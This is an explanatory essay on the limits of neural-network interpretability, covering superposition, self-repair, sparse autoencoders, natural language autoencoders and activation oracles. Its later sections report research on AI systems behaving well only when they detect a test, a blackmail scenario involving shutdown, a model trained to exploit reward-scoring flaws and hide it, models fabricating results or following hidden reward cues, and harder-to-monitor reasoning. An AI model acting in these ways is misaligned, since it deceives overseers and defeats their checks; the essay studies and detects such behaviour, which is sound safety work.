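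If the next layer depends only on whether a feature is present, it can count the feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.25, which also gives correct results for pairs. No threshold works when all three features are present. In Merry and colleagues' terms, every leaf annotation is correct, but the explanation lacks compositional coverage because the features interfere with one another.

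This arrangement does a network little harm if the features are rarely active. If each of the three is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03 percent. A test on 1,000 random inputs would have a 74 percent chance of including no such input.

In a large model, the overlaps are smaller but there are many more of them. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 0.01. About 235 transcoder features are active on an average token in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If they were all equally strong and pointed in random directions, the other 234 would typically shift the reading of any one feature by about 0.01 × √234 ≈ 0.15. Training doesn't place features at random, so this is only a rough estimate.

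### Neurons with several jobs

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Suppose two features have strengths $a$ and $b$, and one neuron computes $a + b$ while another computes $a - b$. Both neurons respond to both features, but their outputs sum to $2a$ and differ by $2b$, so a change of coordinates separates the features completely.

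*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The features can be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons, the network can encode features nonlinearly, or it can use compositional representations that don't consist of features. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore isn't enough to support the pessimistic argument. The problem is worst when a network represents three features with only two numbers, because no change of coordinates can then separate them.

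Even a complete list of features might not make the connections between them readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features must still pass through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. In the plane above, any two features have a dot product of −0.5, so they have a connection even if they never occur in the same text. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

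In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. This weakens one advantage of transcoders, because the part of a connection's strength that holds for all inputs may describe a connection the model never uses.

In earlier work on a toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the researchers had trained the model to implement. Turner and colleagues have since trained a one-layer transformer on language, and they score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. If they could identify the interference accurately, they might delete it and read what remains. But these scores depend on the texts run through the model, so the result would no longer come from the weights alone.

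### Removing a part that has a backup

Redundancy creates a different problem, because a step may happen twice. In the small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where either copy of the input, $A$ or $B$, was enough for the right answer, only removing both does any damage:

| Parts set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Always right |
| $A$ | Always right |
| $B$ | Always right |
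| $A$ and $B$ | Wrong whenever the input is 1 |

If two parts of a network can each do the same job, a researcher who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network can't work without at least one of them. Finding the two parts means testing pairs, and a model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs. If a part has two backups, the researcher has to test triples, of which there are 487,344.

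Language models also have backup components that hardly affect the output until another component is removed. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might encourage backups because it switches off random parts of the network during training. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several families of models and found that later parts of the network made up for some of the loss. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the later parts overcorrected.

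Some of this self-repair comes simply from the normalisation layer at the end of the network, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If one head's contribution disappears, the rescaling makes all the others larger. Rushing and Nanda found that this could make up for as much as 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score of "Austin", and removing it causes later parts of the network to add 2 more points. The score falls by only 1, which understates the head's contribution. The experimenter can measure all 3 points by holding the later parts at their original values, but this puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

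Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, says near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off, partly because self-repair prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions. The claim about self-repair seems too strong as a general rule. If a backup had restored the original answer after the swap to California, Claude would have said "Austin", but it said "Sacramento". Self-repair is mainly a problem when researchers conclude that a part doesn't matter because removing it had little effect.

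### Looking up a fact

Some steps may not contain any smaller steps. In the Dallas graph, the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" stands for a fact that the model memorised. In 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters looks up a similar kind of fact, the sport that a famous athlete plays. They traced the lookup to a few early MLP layers, which combine the parts of the athlete's name. After these layers, a linear probe can read the sport from the residual stream. But the researchers couldn't find interpretable intermediate steps within the layers.

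One suggested explanation for the failure to find intermediate steps in how a network recalls facts is that there may be none. Nothing about the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so a network has to memorize the connection, and a list of unrelated facts has no general rule to break into steps.

Step-by-step checking is still partly possible when a lookup is spread across the early layers, because the whole lookup can count as one step. A researcher can test the claim that "Dallas" leads to "Texas" by changing the city to Oakland, without knowing how those layers produce the result, and can test a list of 1,000 athletes name by name. The explanation then stops at the lookup, much as a proof stops at its axioms. However, the researcher can't predict how the lookup will treat a name that isn't on the list.

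Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, revisited this problem by examining both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but are still readable.

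One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. The two subjects would seem unrelated to someone who looked only at the inputs, but the shared word is obvious in the output.

I still hesitate to call a group of such neurons a chain of steps. If 50 neurons each make the answer "Texas" slightly more likely, they work more like a vote than a sequence. Checking the explanation then means finding out how their contributions combine and how many of the neurons were needed to produce the answer.

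### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to undo superposition, but their reconstructions are imperfect, and the usual score can hide how much is missing. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. It rises to 2.5 when a researcher replaces one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, and to 12 when the researcher sets them to zero. The share of the loss recovered is then

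$$\frac{12 - 2.5}{12 - 2.0} = 0.95$$

Even a score of 95 percent mostly reflects how much damage the zeros do. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) proposed measuring instead how much training an inserted autoencoder would undo. By that measure, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made the model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a circuit may require autoencoders at several layers, which can increase the damage. Neel Nanda replied that the point seemed true, but that the damage is difficult to convert into computing power because the right scaling curve is hard to find.

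These figures are two years old, but Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that the error was still significant and showed "no signs of going away". A small rise in loss can also hide many missing features. Bushnaq notes that an autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or a tenth, might raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit, since many features matter only on rare inputs.

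The remainder, meaning whatever the autoencoder misses, matters for some claims and not others. An intervention can confirm that Claude used a representation of Texas, however large the remainder is. But the claim that Claude used nothing else can't be supported when the remainder is large. In an attribution graph, the remainder appears as error nodes that nobody can interpret.

### Dividing the weights instead

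Some researchers have responded by decomposing the weights rather than the activations. Braun and colleagues introduced one such method in early 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed with a more practical version later that year. The later method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any single input. To test whether a piece is unnecessary for an input, the method scales it down by a random amount and checks whether the output stays about the same.

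If the pieces sum exactly to the whole, they leave no remainder. But an explanation of one answer would list only the pieces that answer needed, and leaving out the rest changes the output slightly, so a smaller version of the problem returns. Researchers also tested the methods in the 2025 papers on toy models, where they already knew roughly what they should find.

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) draws on VPD, a newer method of this kind from the AI startup Goodfire. Applying it to a model's MLPs yielded fewer active pieces than there are MLP neurons, whereas one would expect more if each neuron had to carry parts of many mechanisms. Linsefors thinks that networks compress features in the residual stream, where the need is much greater, and that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much noise. If that is right, the interference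 between connections remains, but the neurons should be easier to read than pessimists assume.

### Training networks with few connections

Another response is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

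The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. They fixed each removed part at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary dense models that predict text equally well. When they instead removed only the circuit and left everything else, performance collapsed.

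The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A reader can follow all nine connections, which is about as close as any language model has come to a short, complete chain. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections, and the explanation leaves out 32 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

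The model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. In the circuit for this task, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. In simplified numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. Among 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the researchers could predict a new error, that the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one.

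Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does fail on longer lists, as do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than its fit to the original prompts, because an incorrect account of the circuit would probably not have predicted the failure.

With the number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. People spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

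One way to explain an existing dense model is to train a sparse model alongside it, using "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Early results are promising, but the sparse model is a replacement model, and someone has to establish how closely it matches the original.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, while the same isn't true of dense models such as Pythia-70m. But a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining every weight separately wouldn't automatically explain the model.

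### The case that networks are already clean

The most direct challenge to the pessimistic argument came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, also co-wrote *Zoom In*.

In one InceptionV1 circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. At the time, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also explains the neuron for cats and cars more simply, as responding to a V shape they share.

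The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture and the same size and training data. If a lack of space caused superposition, smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated things together. Cammarata instead found, across a 300-fold range of sizes, that neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

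For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

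Cammarata thinks much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that grow new branches during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on how one counts such cases, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Almost any neuron can seem to have a single function if the description is broad enough, so a description should be accepted only if it predicts what the neuron will do.

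*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, tested such predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. AI agents described each neuron, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95 percent accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test. For example, the appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and the label "Colorado" would probably pass even though it omits them.

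A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most such a repair could achieve. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap, working independently of Goodfire, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

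The essay's critics doubt that this makes large models understandable. In the article on the post, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but points out that one purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour in unexpected situations, which makes the choice of test prompts crucial.

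The number of neurons is a more concrete obstacle. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold.

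In the Qwen model, the remaining 7.8 percent is still 320 neurons per layer. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neurons for one token. Even if each neuron had an accurate label, people might still not know how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

The recent evidence therefore suggests that individual neurons serve fewer unrelated purposes than researchers believed in 2023, which weakens that half of the second premise. The other half is less affected, because a single answer still depends on a great many neurons.

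### How the laboratories have changed course

The large laboratories have become less interested in explaining whole networks. In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model.

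The team was disappointed with its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It also found it hard to judge how useful it was to lower the reconstruction error when the remaining error was still substantial. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

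Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent because the model often recognised the tests and behaved well. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of the rest of the computation.

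Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

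One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator may only need to establish what the model represented when it acted, which is a much narrower task than explaining everything it computed.

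The more ambitious approach still attracts commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn in interpretability is a mistake. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries by predicting the practical benefits. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on the same tasks, only work that outperforms them will survive,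 whether or not it produces understanding.

The limits of partial explanations also give researchers a reason to continue. The test of Sonnet 4.5 worked because researchers already suspected that the model recognised evaluations, so they knew which direction to look for. To conclude that a model has no other hidden reason for behaving well, they would need to account for the rest of the computation too. Google DeepMind's team considers that far out of reach at present, but doesn't rule out achieving it with more time and investment.

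## Explanations of activations written by a second model

A second model that describes activations in ordinary words might reveal reasons that nobody had suspected. But each description is a paragraph about the network's state at one token and one layer, not a chain of steps, and the model that wrote it is as opaque as the network.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, test such paragraphs by how well another model can rebuild the activation from them.

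### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. They leave the first unchanged and record its activation $h$ at a single token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. The second copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with $h$ inserted where a word's embedding would normally be. It writes four or five short passages, $z$. The third copy, the reconstructor $R$, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It receives $z$, but not the original prompt or activation, and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of $h$.

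Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\ \|h - R(z)\|_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through sampled words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

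The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50, and reconstructing from the text gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Neither formula contains a term for readability or truth. To make the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. These were guesses, based on each text, about what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. This stage alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and a penalty later kept the verbalizer close to the summaries' style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became gibberish while the score rose.

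### What a good reconstruction establishes

The reconstructor receives only the text, so a high score means that the text as a whole carries a lot of information about the activation. A single sentence may still be false, and may even raise the score if the two models have learned to use it to encode something other than its ordinary meaning.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) produced such private codes in small networks that read artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer made false claims that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a detail that the network hadn't yet read when Dingeto recorded the activation. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored the false claims but still relied on the true ones.

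Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the information isn't in the exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against codes like Dingeto's, because a false name or number would survive paraphrase and translation.

A reconstruction can also succeed when most of the details make no difference. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims written by a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced them one at a time with false alternatives, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of the claims. Overall reconstruction was still good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words but survived paraphrasing,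 so it seems to depend mostly on the general topic. The 2 percent is a lower bound, because a control test of the same kind detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Even so, the 0.84 can't be used to decide whether to believe a particular name or date.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more general objection. They imagine a description with two claims: that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. If so, the score would be the same even if the second claim were false or missing.

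They accept that such a claim sometimes changes the reconstruction, but argue that it then raises the score by bringing the estimate closer, not by being true. That is correct, but true claims often bring the estimate closer than false ones do. If a model's activation depends on which rhyme it has planned, a description with the wrong rhyme will usually give a worse estimate. The score is least useful for claims about what a state does, because a true and a false account of its role can both identify the same state.

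### Wrong in detail, usually right in theme

The easiest claims to check are those about the text the original model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare these claims with the text, and found that the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 was right about themes more often than about names or quotations. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a Joseon dynasty chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

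Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this as a rule of thumb, but ten matching descriptions are weaker evidence than ten independent reports, because the same verbalizer produced them all from similar activations.

On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one would expect it to fall if false claims contribute less to the reconstruction.

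Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reward accuracy directly. They trained autoencoders for the small model Qwen3-8B and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the claims. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. For example, when the text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy wrote of an academic event in a "likely university setting". Rewarding accuracy only in the last 50 rounds of training made the claims more accurate without making them nearly as vague.

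More training on reconstruction doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions revealed how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem, or what period a passage of prose came from. Scores on both tests rose early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space and may have replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

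Dingeto's remedy is to train the network under study so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. In a small Pythia model, the probe ranked a true claim by the verbalizer above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without this training. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the method loses the main advantage of an open-ended description.

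### Editing the text and searching the training data

Claims about what a model will do require a different check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, the verbalizer's description contained the word "rabbit".

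To test whether this reflected a plan, they edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}) \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

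The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

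A second experiment avoids the objection that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, which made odd answers much more common. The edited description gave no instruction to choose odd numbers, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have responded to the change as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that the altered state influences the choice, but it doesn't settle whether to call that state a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

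Evidence for an explanation can sometimes be found outside the model, in its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This confirms the hypothesis the descriptions suggested, but it does not verify every sentence in them.

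### A model's unspoken belief that it is being tested

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in staged situations to see whether it misbehaves. In one situation, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer in one run and wrote nothing about being tested, but the verbalizer wrote, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

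There is no record of whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect such a belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They examined descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response, and counted the response as showing test awareness if a grader saw signs of it in any of the 50. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were within noise. They also steered the model with a direction derived from a prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding the direction raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

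Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but point out that an activation encoding artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes in the same way as a belief about being tested. One published example supports them, because the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model can recognise a format without concluding anything about being tested. Format alone can't easily explain the steering result, since the prompts stayed the same, but that result may show only that the verbalizer can detect an idea the researchers have just inserted.

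The percentages also depend on how the researchers counted. A response counted as aware if the grader flagged even one of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, those errors alone would make about 5 percent of responses count as aware. In the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

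Researchers can check a hidden belief or motive more directly if they planted it. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models' answers, and to conceal that it does so. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools.

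Bazzani and Mossing ran a test closer to ordinary use. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it couldn't complete and kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records". In honest transcripts, the judge found signs of invention in only about 1 percent of descriptions. Because the researchers know that Qwen made up the result, the difference between the invented and honest transcripts is evidence that its activations often contain information about the invention.

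### Activation oracles

A verbalizer describes whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations into the oracle's prompt next to a question, such as whether a film review is positive. They trained the oracle on about a million examples whose answers they could work out from the original text.

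They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of attempts, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing natural language autoencoders to 12 such models, and the descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between the secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models tested.

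These successes are stronger evidence because the secret word wasn't in the prompt. On many other tasks, an oracle can work out the nearby text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. This problem is known as text inversion, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to it. The paper also reports that oracles gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for specifics.

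A question about an activation can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers for Opus 4.6, which describe activations, and turned them into oracles, which answer questions about them. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers therefore trust unprompted descriptions more, such as those that mentioned Russian when nobody had asked about it.

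In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues made the oracle's answers less vague and less often invented, mainly by improving the training questions. They also asked the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of the ten attempts agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases had such an answer. Checking for agreement doesn't catch mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

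### Predicting what the model would do

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps predict the model's behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked if eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it doesn't, the explanation was misleading about the model. The paper found that models' explanations often failed this test, and that more plausible explanations did no better.

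*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompts to discover its causes. In one case, involving a short program with a function randomNum(max, min), Google's Gemma 3 answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

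The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also consult an autoencoder's descriptions, an activation oracle or the features of a sparse autoencoder. None of these improved its predictions. Across a range of settings on Gemma, they changed the chance of ranking a true claim about an edit above a false one by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

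This result is the most damaging for anyone who wants to use these descriptions to explain behaviour. Three of the four people who ran the study had helped to develop natural language autoencoders. The descriptions could still be true, since a true description adds nothing if the conversation already contains the same information. Opus also couldn't intervene on the model, so the study didn't test the edit-and-steer method that worked for the couplet. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. After early training, their own autoencoders hardly improved at identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

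Training Qwen3-8B on the results of such edits helped more. The model became much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect its answers, even in settings the training hadn't covered. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose making agreement between a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour a general aim of training. But Karvonen and colleagues found that a different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from evidence about Qwen's behaviour, with no sign that Qwen has special access to its own internal states.

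Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the autoencoders contributed to Anthropic's case studies. They described four of the behaviours, including the Russian replies and the planned rhyme, to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For each behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The comparison slightly favours the guessing models, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. A list of plausible causes also doesn't show which one is right, and for the Russian replies it was the faulty training data that settled this.
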